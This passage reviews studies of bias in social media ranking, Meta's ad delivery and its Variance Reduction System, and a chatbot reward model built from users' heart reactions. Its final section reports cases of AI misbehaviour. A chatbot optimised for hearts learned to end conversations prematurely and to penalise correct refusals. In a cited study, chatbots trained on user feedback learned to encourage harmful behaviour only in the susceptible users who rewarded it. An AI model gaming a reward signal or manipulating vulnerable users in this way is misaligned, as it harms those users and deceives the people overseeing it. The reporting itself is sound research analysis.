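People You May Know may still be biased, even though no bias was detected. In the original American sample, the interval excludes an own-group lead of more than 0.19 places, but once the sample is reweighted to match the population, the interval includes a lead as large as News Feed's. In India, the difference between the two products could be due to chance. All these figures also describe only the order of the first 60 suggestions. The system could leave many out-group candidates off the list and still rank the rest evenly.

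### Can overall inequality reveal group gaps?

An audit like this requires recording each author's race or religion, which platforms often can't do. In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) asked whether a measure that needs no demographic data could be used instead. They describe 269 million tweets by 739,000 Twitter users linked to US voter records, but their final analysis covers only the 174,600 authors who tweeted at least once in every month of 2021.

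For each day, they calculated the Gini coefficient of likes and retweets across authors, which is 0 if everyone gets the same number and close to 1 if a few people get nearly all of them. The coefficient stayed above 0.93. They then compared the coefficient with two measures of the gaps between groups. The average gap is the typical distance between a group's mean engagement and the average of all the groups' means. The widest gap is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest group mean to the highest.

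| Authors grouped by | Correlation of Gini with the average gap | Correlation of Gini with the widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Political affiliation | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Overall inequality therefore indicates average gaps fairly well but the widest gaps poorly. For groups defined by both race and politics, its correlation with the average gap reached 0.78. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that overall inequality is unrelated to political gaps, but their results support this only for the widest gap.

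Even the stronger correlations may come partly from the measure itself. Doubling everyone's likes would double the average gap but leave the Gini coefficient and the widest gap unchanged. On a busy day when a few tweets go viral, the Gini coefficient and the average gap could both rise without any group being treated differently.

Reducing overall inequality also doesn't necessarily help the groups that are behind. In one of the paper's toy examples, two people from different groups swap their shares of a resource. The average gap between groups falls from 13.33 to zero, but overall inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, stays at 0.25. A platform could investigate when inequality rises, but it would still miss a bias like News Feed's if each group gained as many readers among its own members as it lost among others.

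### Giving more weight to deliberate signals

If quick clicks are the problem, a platform could rely more on what users say they want. Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users to rate posts, training a model to predict where clicks and ratings differ, and using its predictions to correct the ranking of all posts. The platform wouldn't need to know anyone's race. In the American audit, ranking only by the ratings would have removed nearly all of the racial gap.

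Their other proposal compares a quick signal with a slower one. Suppose out-group posts get 6% fewer likes and 2% fewer comments than equally valued own-group posts. The platform can measure the 4-point difference in bias between likes and comments, but it can't measure the 2 points common to both without knowing how fast the bias shrinks as people think harder. The method also assumes that a like and a comment express the same preference.

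Slower signals, such as replies, are much rarer. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recorded 31,536 views of posts on X but only 961 likes, reposts and replies. Replies made up 6.8% of these responses, or about one for every 480 views. A response rate estimated from replies alone would have about four times the percentage error of one estimated from all three signals. The data would be thinnest for small groups of authors. The 961 responses came from 149 of the 1,023 people whose views the researchers recorded, so a ranking based on them would depend heavily on a minority of users.

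A signal that takes more effort isn't necessarily more considered, either. Epstein and colleagues compared users' stated values with the values expressed in the posts they responded to. These are the average correlations:

| Response | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replying to a post takes longer than liking it, but people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users this was no longer true, as 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said boosting predicted replies 15-fold for friends' posts had cut posts designed to provoke anger by an order of magnitude, but gave no data.

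Asking people directly avoids that confusion, but their considered preferences can also favour their own side. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had 806 Twitter users rate tweets from their engagement-ranked and chronological feeds in February 2023. Reordering the tweets by these ratings reduced hostility towards political opponents, but it may also have shown people more views they already agreed with. Milli and colleagues point out that there were only 20 tweets per user to reorder, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side.

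Newer experiments have mixed results on how much such feeds would differ. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), when people configured feeds around their own values, the order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults' own rankings differed from an engagement-maximising feed more than random rankings did, but contained a similar amount of content from across the political spectrum.

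These experiments concern values and politics, so they don't show whether deliberate signals would move posts by friends of another race or religion up the feed. The largest of the recent field experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tested five alternative ranking systems on 9,386 social media users. Four aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. A similar experiment could answer the question by randomly giving some users a feed ranked by their ratings and recording where out-group friends' posts appear.

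## Housing and job advertisements: Meta's use of reinforcement learning to correct delivery

An advert on Facebook has to beat other adverts in an auction before anyone sees it. Meta, Facebook's owner, runs one whenever a user is about to reach an advertising slot. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the winner is the advert with the highest total value:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

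The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website. The model bases this prediction on records of clicks and similar responses.

An employer who asks to reach everyone can end up reaching only men, either because the model predicts that men are more likely to click or because other advertisers bid more to reach women. Suppose the employer bids $10 per click, leaving aside the quality score. If the model predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click, the advert is worth 20 cents in an auction to reach a man and 10 cents in one to reach a woman. If the best rival advert is worth 15 cents in both, only men see the job. If the model instead predicts 2% for everyone, but shops compete harder for female customers, the best rival might be worth 15 cents for men and 25 cents for women, and again only men see the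 job.

### Price and predicted response in the audits

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues measured the two effects separately. To test the effect of price, they targeted the same advert at the same audience on daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached on the smallest budgets and under 45% on the largest. This is probably because women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had suggested this explanation earlier, after their adverts for careers in science and technology went mostly to men even though women clicked more often.

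To isolate predicted response, Ali and colleagues ran different adverts at the same time, with the same audience and budget. All of them faced the same competition for each user, so price alone could not explain why one reached more women than another. They advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different images. These were some of the largest skews:

| Job advertised | Who saw the adverts |
|---|---|
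| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | over 65% women, over 75% Black |

Facebook reports the gender of an advert's audience but not its race. The researchers therefore uploaded lists of Black voters from some regions of North Carolina and white voters from others, and inferred race from the region where each advert appeared. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions.

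The housing adverts showed little skew by gender but a clear one by race. Adverts for luxury rentals reached an audience that was about 73% Black, compared with 51% for cheap houses to buy. A generic advert linking to Google, which ran alongside them, reached roughly the same share of Black users as the rental adverts, so the 73% figure does not show that Facebook steered the rentals towards Black users. The unusual result was for the cheap houses, whose adverts went to white users more often than the generic advert did.

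These skews didn't depend on how users responded to the new adverts. In another test, the researchers took pictures that would typically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank square. Among all US users, the audience for the "male" squares was still 58% men, compared with 44% for the "female" ones. Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested. Old response data can therefore skew an advert's delivery before anyone has had a chance to click on it.

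A later audit, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), controlled for qualifications, since an employer might defend a gender skew by arguing that fewer women are qualified. It still found a skew on Facebook but none on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can deliver job adverts without one.

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) examined adverts for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. It took adverts from the schools' own pages and compared them in pairs. Delivery differed significantly by race in two of the three pairs, even after a correction for multiple tests.

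All these audits measured the delivery of the researchers' own adverts. Ali and colleagues point out that other adverts for lumberjacks might reach a different audience. The audits are strong evidence that neutral targeting doesn't guarantee neutral delivery, but they can't measure the average skew across Facebook.

### Why Meta chose to correct the outcome

Meta had already restricted targeting. Since a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, it has not let US advertisers of housing, jobs or credit choose an audience by age or gender, and any location they choose must have a radius of at least 15 miles. Meta also said it would remove features that describe protected characteristics from the models that deliver such adverts.

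Meta acknowledges that delivery can still be uneven because people's interests and the competition for their attention differ. Women may have fewer role models in physics, for instance, and so show less interest in physics careers. A model that accurately predicted fewer clicks from women would repeat an existing disadvantage. Because more accurate predictions wouldn't help, Meta decided to adjust who sees the adverts. This also addresses skew whether it comes from predicted clicks or from price.

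The result was the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which Meta applied to all US housing adverts. It compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

### Measuring the gap

An impression is one showing of an advert to one user. The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For each group g, VRS calculates two shares:

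- E_g, the eligible ratio: group g's share of all advert impressions in the eligible audience over those 30 days
- D_g, the delivery ratio: group g's share of this advert's impressions

variance = ½ · Σ_g | D_g − E_g |

Variance here means the shuffle distance, the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the baseline, not the variance used in statistics. For example, if the eligible ratios are 15% Black, 20% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other, and the delivery ratios are 25%, 20%, 47% and 8%, the variance is 10%, because 8% of impressions would have to move from the Black group to the white group and 2% from the Black group to the other group.

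The baseline depends on how many eligible people are in each group and how much they use Meta's apps. If 100 women and 100 men are eligible, and over the month each woman saw 600 adverts and each man 400, the eligible ratio is 60% women. An even split would then count as a variance of 10%. This is reasonable in one way, because somebody who rarely opens Facebook has few chances to see any advert, but it also means that a group that uses Facebook less is expected to get a smaller share of the housing adverts.

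Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses US census data to calculate the probability that a person with a given surname and postcode belongs to each racial group. Meta assigns the most likely group, using a threshold of 50%. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, warn that ignoring errors in such estimates can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose an audience should be half Black and half white, but 60% of an advert's impressions go to Black users. If the method puts one person in five in the wrong group, the measured share is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, so VRS would record a variance of 6% instead of the true 10%.

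To protect privacy, Meta counts impressions in batches and adds random noise to each batch before updating an advert's totals. Suppose a batch has 50 impressions and the noise typically shifts a group's count by 5. Noise from separate batches partly cancels, so after four batches the total is typically off by 10 out of 200 impressions, or 5%. After 100 batches it is typically off by 50 out of 5,000, or 1%, so the measurements are least reliable for adverts with few impressions. Imana and colleagues note that Meta has not published the real batch size or the strength of the noise.

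### A reward that ignores clicks

VRS decides whether to raise an advert's bid for a particular user. The pharmacy and ARMMAN rewarded a policy when people responded. VRS's reward depends only on who saw the advert:

R = − Σ_g sign(D_g − E_g) · n_g

Here n_g is the number of impressions that went to group g in the latest batch, and the sign is +1 if the group was over its eligible ratio when the batch began and −1 if it was under. Suppose women had been getting too few impressions and the next 50 go to 35 women and 15 men. The reward is 35 − 15 = 20.

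Because of the batching and noise, the training data contain a total reward for each batch but don't show which impressions raised it and which lowered it. Timmaraju and colleagues train a neural network to score each impression so that the scores in a batch add up to roughly the recorded reward. Over many batches, the network learns which kinds of user tend to raise the total. The system then chooses an action in one step, as in a contextual bandit, and raises the bid if the predicted score is above zero.

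The training is offline. A simulator replays auctions from Meta's logs while a random policy selects which bids to raise, so the data have good overlap, at least for simulated auctions. The researchers also add a mirrored copy of each batch, in which the underserved and overserved groups swap places, so that the network trains on both situations equally often.

The network receives the sign of each group's gap and a user representation, a list of numbers that summarises what Meta knows about the user. It never receives the user's gender or race. A separate model trained on click data produces the user representation, without using features that state or derive from protected characteristics.

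The network can only work if the list still helps it to distinguish between groups. If an advert has reached too few women, the ideal score for a user is the probability that the user is a woman minus the probability that the user is a man. A user whose behaviour suggests a 70% chance of being a woman would get 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and VRS would raise the bid. Women and men are easier to distinguish when their clicks differ more, so VRS relies on some of the same differences in response that help to skew delivery. It may also make mistakes about people who are untypical of their group. For example, a woman whose clicks resemble most men's could miss out on a flat while VRS raises bids to reach more women.

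This resembles the compromise Zhou proposed for benefit reminders, which used group membership in training but not in decisions about individuals. Quick clicks may be poor evidence of what people want, as in Facebook's feed, but here they only need to indicate which demographic group a person is likely to belong to.

VRS uses separate networks for gender and race, and raises a bid only if both vote to raise it. Suppose an advert has reached too few women but too many Black users. For a user who is probably a Black woman, the gender network votes to raise the bid and the race network votes against it, so VRS doesn't raise it. This could matter if the advert had reached too few Black women in particular, because VRS doesn't measure combinations of gender and race.

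### Raising and lowering bids

VRS changes an auction through a multiplier:

total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

In this formula, the advertiser's bid is what an impression is worth to the advertiser, so it already takes the predicted response into account. Suppose this bid is 2, the quality bid is 1 and the strongest rival's total is 4. The housing advert would need a multiplier of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 to match that total. VRS uses one fixed multiplier instead of calculating one for each auction, and sets it large enough to bring a housing advert to the top about 40% of the time.

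In a second version, VRS lowers the bid whenever it would otherwise have left it unchanged. It multiplies the bid by a fixed number small enough to push an advert to the bottom about 85% of the time. A tied vote would then apparently count against the user, since it would lower the bid for the Black woman in the example.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in the simulator and then for two weeks on Meta's platforms. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10%, among those with at least 300 impressions.

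| Test | Reduction for gender | Reduction for race |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, bids only raised | 84.08% | 50.79% |
| Simulation, bids raised or lowered | 92.25% | 67.68% |
| Live, bids only raised | 53.77% | 30.45% |
| Live, bids raised or lowered | 76.36% | 53.95% |

These are relative reductions, and the paper doesn't give the share of adverts that missed the threshold beforehand. If that share was 40% for race, the better live version would have reduced it to about 18%. An advert that improved from 11% to 9% counts as a success, but one that improved from 40% to 12% doesn't.

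Racial disparities were harder to correct than gender disparities in every test. That is unsurprising, since Meta had to balance four racial groups instead of two genders, and had to estimate each person's race.

VRS performed less well in practice than in simulation. Timmaraju and colleagues say this was because the infrastructure needed to serve live adverts added overhead and the simulator didn't fully reproduce the auctions. It replayed a simplified version of past auctions, so it probably missed some of the effects of changing bids, such as an advertiser's budget running out sooner. The controller had also trained in the same simulator, which may have made its results there look better.

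The live reductions fell further short of the simulated ones when VRS could only raise bids. They were 36% smaller for gender and 40% smaller for race, compared with 17% and 20% when VRS could also lower bids. Lowering a bid may be more dependable because auctions are usually easy to lose.

### An outside test and Upturn's objections

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help. They ran each advert twice, once with a label declaring it a housing advert, which turns VRS on, and once without. Running a real housing advert without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so they used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. They used three audiences for each advert and tested gender and race separately, which made 36 pairs.

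VRS reduced the racial gaps. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without VRS, but with it the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gender gaps were mostly under 5% even without VRS. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the adverts with VRS turned on. This is somewhat circular, because those adverts will naturally be close to their own average. However, the estimate of 42% Black users was close to the 43% they calculated separately from how many people on their lists had matching accounts.

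However, the adverts with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per thousand people reached rose by 12.02%.

Upturn, a US non-profit, drew on this research to criticize VRS. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) makes three main objections. All three rest on Imana and colleagues' work, so they don't add independent evidence.

Meta measures variance by counting impressions, not the number of people who see an advert. If an advert for a flat appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each gender has 100 impressions. If the baseline is also even, the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman know about the flat. Meta counts impressions because its auction sells them, and the US government agreed to that measure, but neither reason answers the objection. Counting only the first time each user sees an advert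 would measure access better.

Total exposure can fall because the targets allow Meta to close a gap by showing an advert to fewer people in the group that is ahead. In four of six tests of the hair advert, both groups being compared lost reach. Nobody benefits from equality achieved this way, as in the earlier example of withholding text reminders.

Total reach can also fall for a better reason, which is that some of the budget now goes to people who cost more to reach. Suppose reaching a man costs 1 cent and reaching a woman costs 1.5 cents. A $20 budget could reach 2,000 men and no women, or 800 of each. The second option reaches 400 fewer people, but 800 women learn about a home they would otherwise have missed. Imana and colleagues suggest, as one possible remedy, a rule that total exposure must never fall. That rule would prohibit the second option unless the budget grew. A rule that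 only prohibits reducing exposure for every group at once would allow it.

Advertisers pay more under VRS, which bids on their behalf without telling them how it has changed their bids or costs. Some extra cost is hard to avoid if one group is more expensive to reach, but Meta could pay part of it.

The 12% figure may not be due to VRS alone. Under Meta's policy, labelling an advert as housing also removes sensitive features from the models that deliver it, which could make the predictions less accurate and the advert more expensive. The two adverts in each pair also went to separate audiences, to stop them from competing with each other, so they faced slightly different competing adverts. Repeating the test on three audiences reduces the effect of this difference in competition, but not the effect of removing the features.

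Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They divided the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people than VRS in every group, which suggests that much of the lost reach was avoidable. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal reach. At the prices in the example above, spending $10 on each gender would reach 1,000 men and 667 women. Housing advertisers can't target by gender or race, so Meta would have to divide the money for them. Meta would then be sorting individuals by gender and estimated race, which VRS was designed to avoid.

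Ebadolahi also objects that the targets count every advert equally, however many impressions it has. For adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance has to be 10% or less in 91.7% of cases for gender and 81.0% for race. Meta could therefore leave 19% of these adverts with a racial variance above 10%. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political adverts with 1.3 billion impressions in total. If the exempt 19% were the largest adverts, they would account for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta exempts the largest adverts, but the targets wouldn't prevent it.

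The protection appears to be much weaker for job adverts. Meta extended VRS to jobs and credit voluntarily, without the legal targets that apply to housing. When Imana and colleagues gave the hair advert a housing label, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label the figure was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% with no label. They tested only one advert, on three audiences, but the results were consistent. The results also support the view that VRS caused most of the change under the housing label, since Meta removes sensitive features under all three labels.

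### The settlement after June 2026

The case began in 2018 with a complaint from the US housing department. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build VRS and pay $115,054, the largest penalty the Act then allowed. Because the two sides settled, the court didn't rule on whether skewed delivery by an algorithm is illegal.

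Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), an outside reviewer had to check every four months whether Meta was meeting its targets. If Meta missed them twice in a row, either side could start a formal dispute process. The reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, had issued five reports by the end of 2024. It checked Meta's sampling, race estimates and calculations. For one report, Guidehouse had no disaggregated data, so it created a synthetic data set representing ten days of adverts. It could check that Meta had applied the formulas correctly, but it could do little to confirm who had seen the adverts. It also received no information about costs, so its reports couldn't have revealed the cost increase that Imana and colleagues found.

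The two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023, which extended the settlement to four years. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. The court's docket showed no extension as of early November 2025. Unless the parties agreed to one later, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run VRS or report its results. The government's promise not to bring a related housing case lasted for the same period, so it would also have ended.

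ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' policies, found that Meta still had a page of separate rules for employment, housing and financial adverts in September 2026. Meta generally fixes the age range for these adverts at 18 to 65 and over. But such restrictions apply to the audience an advertiser chooses, and the skews in the audits appeared even though the researchers had chosen their audiences neutrally.

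## Heart reactions in Meta AI: a reward model built from the few who respond

Meta used a reward that ignored clicks to correct the delivery of its housing adverts. For its chatbot, Meta AI, it built a reward from the hearts users can give an answer they like by pressing and holding on it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users do this for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The Meta researchers trained a reward model on the hearts and used it to change how the chatbot talks to people, including those who never send one.

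Chatbot makers usually pay annotators to judge answers under written guidelines, then train the reward model on those judgements. Han and colleagues object that annotators may not want what ordinary users want. This is reasonable, but the users who send hearts may not be typical either.

### Learning to predict a heart

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs ratings partly because hearts had the strongest positive link with whether new users came back. Users whose share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. Ten points is a huge difference, since the average share is 0.1%. The analysis adjusts for first-day use, but it still compares different people. Someone who sends hearts to a chatbot may simply enjoy chatbots and would have come back anyway.

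The reward model, P[Love], learned from a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Hearts were so rare in raw traffic that a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore upsampled the hearts, raising their share to 10% of the training examples.

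On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] scored a randomly chosen answer with a heart above a randomly chosen one without a heart 85% of the time. But the two answers usually come from different people talking about different things. A model could do well by detecting the kinds of conversation in which people send hearts, even if it couldn't predict which of two answers a given person would prefer.

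Han and colleagues studied a related problem on a public data set with a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt. They kept one answer from each pair at random and trained a model on these single answers. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a model trained on the pairs. However, the random selection gave every prompt the same chance of a positive label, whereas some people and some topics hardly ever produce a heart.

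In the most impressive result, P[Love] scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried it. Even with only ten versions, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99. But the correlation is with the total number of hearts, so if one group of users sent most of them, a model that had learned only that group's tastes could achieve an equally high correlation.

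### The price of more hearts

To train the chatbot, the researchers combined P[Love] with two reward models trained on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The system generated four answers to each prompt and learned from the best, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and P[Love] 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

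| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Increase in hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is convincing, but the 9.7% increase is less so. Han and colleagues' significance test treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many prompts and a few enthusiasts could account for many of the 97 extra hearts. If such clustering doubled the variance, the p-value for the 9.7% increase would rise from 0.03 to about 0.13. The 28% increase would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as large.

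The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because scores of this kind have no fixed zero. A drop of 0.25 points would mean, very roughly, that annotators preferred the original version's answer 56% of the time.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, probably because people send hearts as they leave. P[Love] gave high scores to farewells, and the version with the largest weight on hearts began ending conversations before users had finished. Its stock phrases included "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

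Farewells can't explain much of the increase in hearts, though. Even if each additional "bye" message was twice as likely to get a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%. The more cheerful tone the researchers noticed is a more likely cause.

Users rarely send a heart when the chatbot declines a request, so P[Love] also penalised some refusals that were correct. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. This seems to have prevented most of the harm, since safety violations rose by less than 1.5 percentage points and didn't rise further when hearts got more weight.

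Public chat logs contain a similar pattern. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were trying to get a chatbot to break its rules and praised it when it did. But under 3% of answers were refusals, and these were about as common before complaints as before praise.

### No results by demographic group

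Han and colleagues broke down the results of their live test only by what people used the chatbot for. Among the ten most common uses, hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Neither the main results nor the appendices give figures by age, gender, race, language or country. The researchers analysed de-identified conversations, which protects users but would make such a breakdown harder.

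Demographic bias in P[Love] is an inference, because the paper doesn't show that people who send hearts come disproportionately from any demographic group. It shows that the signal comes from a tiny share of messages, that the reward model reflects the habits of those people, and that training the chatbot with it changed the chatbot's manner. The paper doesn't establish that other users liked the new manner less.

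Even a breakdown by group might have missed a moderate loss. Suppose one group sent 200 of the 1,000 hearts in the original version. If the new version reduced that group's hearts by 10%, the count would fall by 20, which is about how much two such counts typically differ by chance.

### How a reward model could inherit the difference

In a hypothetical example, two groups each receive a million messages from a chatbot. Group F sends hearts freely, for 0.2% of messages, while group R is more reserved and sends them for 0.05%. An engineer keeps every message that received a heart and adds enough randomly chosen messages without hearts to make the hearted ones 10% of the training data.

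| | Group F | Group R |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the log | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hearts | 2,000 | 500 |
| Messages without hearts in the training data | about 11,240 | about 11,260 |
| Hearts as a share of the group's training examples | 15.1% | 4.3% |

Group F supplies 80% of the hearts before and after upsampling, because the procedure treats all hearts alike. Collecting a log ten times as large wouldn't change that share either.

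If group R sends a quarter as many hearts for every answer, the ranking of answers to the same prompt doesn't change, as with the clinic's messages. The lower rate therefore doesn't affect the step in which Han and colleagues' chatbot learned from the best of four answers to each prompt.

Averages over many prompts don't have this protection. Suppose the log contains equal numbers of warm and plain answers, and the groups prefer different tones:

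| Hearts per million messages | Group F | Group R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm answers | 2,400 | 300 | 2,700 |
| Plain answers | 1,600 | 700 | 2,300 |

If the company replaced a plain chatbot with a warm one, a live test would find 17% more hearts overall, but Group R's hearts would fall by 57%. This difference matters because Han and colleagues recommend checking a new version's average P[Love] score before release, alongside tests of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

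Comparing each group with its own average would reverse the decision, because group F gives warm answers 20% more hearts than its average, while group R gives plain answers 40% more than its average. This assumes that the groups care equally about the answers and differ only in how readily they press the heart, which can't be checked from the log. If group R sends fewer hearts because the chatbot matters less to its members, the adjustment gives their preferences too much weight.

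A reward model could in principle learn to reward each group's preferred tone. P[Love] takes the conversation as input, without the user's age or gender, but a user's topics and writing style can reveal something about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how sensitive training can be to such clues in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on simulated ratings. Even when as few as 2% of users would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to encourage those users and behaved normally with the rest.

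So a small group isn't always outvoted, although in this case its influence didn't benefit its members. The simulation also made the task easy, because each user's background hinted at whether they were gullible or independent. If groups F and R wrote in much the same way, the reward model would have to score answers for both by a single average, and warm answers would score highest.

### When no heart means almost nothing

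Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the underlying problem as a product:

recorded reaction = liked the answer × acted on it

The log records 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart, so a 0 can mean that the user disliked the answer or liked it and did nothing. Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's answers and send hearts for 0.1% of all answers, and only for answers they like. Then the chance that a user liked an answer without a heart is (60 − 0.1)/(100 − 0.1), or 59.96%. The reward model, P[Love], can still predict hearts accurately, but a low score is poor evidence that people dislike an answer.

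Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate how likely users are to like an answer and another to estimate how likely they are to react. They tested the method on annotated data with most of the ratings hidden. On one data set, their method explained 52% of the variation in true preferences, compared with 15% for a model that treated every missing reaction as a dislike. The method gives unbiased results only if it estimates the hidden probabilities correctly, which is hard because the log records only their product. A 0.1% heart rate could mean that users liked 60% of answers and reacted to one in 600 of those, or that they liked 20% and reacted to one in 200.

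Outside information about how often users react can help correct this bias. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used simulated thumbs ratings to estimate the share of good answers. Estimates from the raw ratings were off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A model that weighted each topic by its share of all conversations, and had rough prior information about how often users give each kind of rating, was off by 4 to 13 points. Similar models without the prior information were off by 22 to 33. An operator could use demographic groups in place of topics, but would need to know who belonged to each group and how readily its members rated answers.

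### Who leaves feedback

The example of groups F and R matters in practice only if real groups react at different rates. A 2020 survey suggests that they sometimes do. In *Voice of the Users*, Tizard, Rietz and Blincoe asked 1,040 software users, mostly in New Zealand and Germany, whether they had ever written feedback online.

| Where they had written feedback | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | 20.3% | 14.5% |
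| Product forums | 18.0% | 8.1% |
| Social media | 8.2% | 5.7% |

People aged 35 to 44 wrote the most, though the sample included only 50 of them. On app stores, 27% of people who had worked in software had left a written review, compared with 16% of everyone else. White and Asian respondents did not differ significantly. About 62% of the sample were students, so these figures may not hold for users in general.

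Writing a review takes more effort than pressing a heart, and easier responses may come from a wider range of people. In the same survey, 18% had written an app review but 52% had given a star rating, and two thirds of the raters did so only when the app prompted them.

There is less evidence on chatbots, and it suggests smaller differences. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, of whom 76% had given a thumbs rating. Daily users were more likely to have given one. The types of feedback were mostly proportional across demographic groups, although written comments varied by region. But the researchers sought people who had given feedback, and 84% of their sample had, so the survey can't be used to measure how ordinary users differ in their willingness to respond.

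Health apps allow a better comparison when they hold records of the people who didn't respond. *High Patient Satisfaction with a Digital Care Platform After Thoracolumbar Spine Surgery* (2026) compared 881 patients who answered an in-app survey with 848 who did not, and found similar proportions of men and women in the two groups. Those who didn't answer were slightly older, averaging 57.8 years against 56.2. These patients had a shared reason to answer, and about half did, so they are a poor guide to who sends a heart reaction to a chatbot.

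It would also be risky to guess from stereotypes who sends more hearts. *Through a Gender Lens* (2017) found that hearts made up 19.4% of the emojis sent by male Android users and 17.6% of those sent by female users, although many people might expect women to send more hearts. These figures are shares of emojis, so they don't show who sends more hearts overall, let alone who sends more to a machine.

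Even if everyone reacted at the same rate, an old log could overrepresent some groups because the mix of users has changed. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users with typically masculine or feminine names, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. A reward model trained on ratings from early 2024 would have learned mostly from men, although women may now be the majority.

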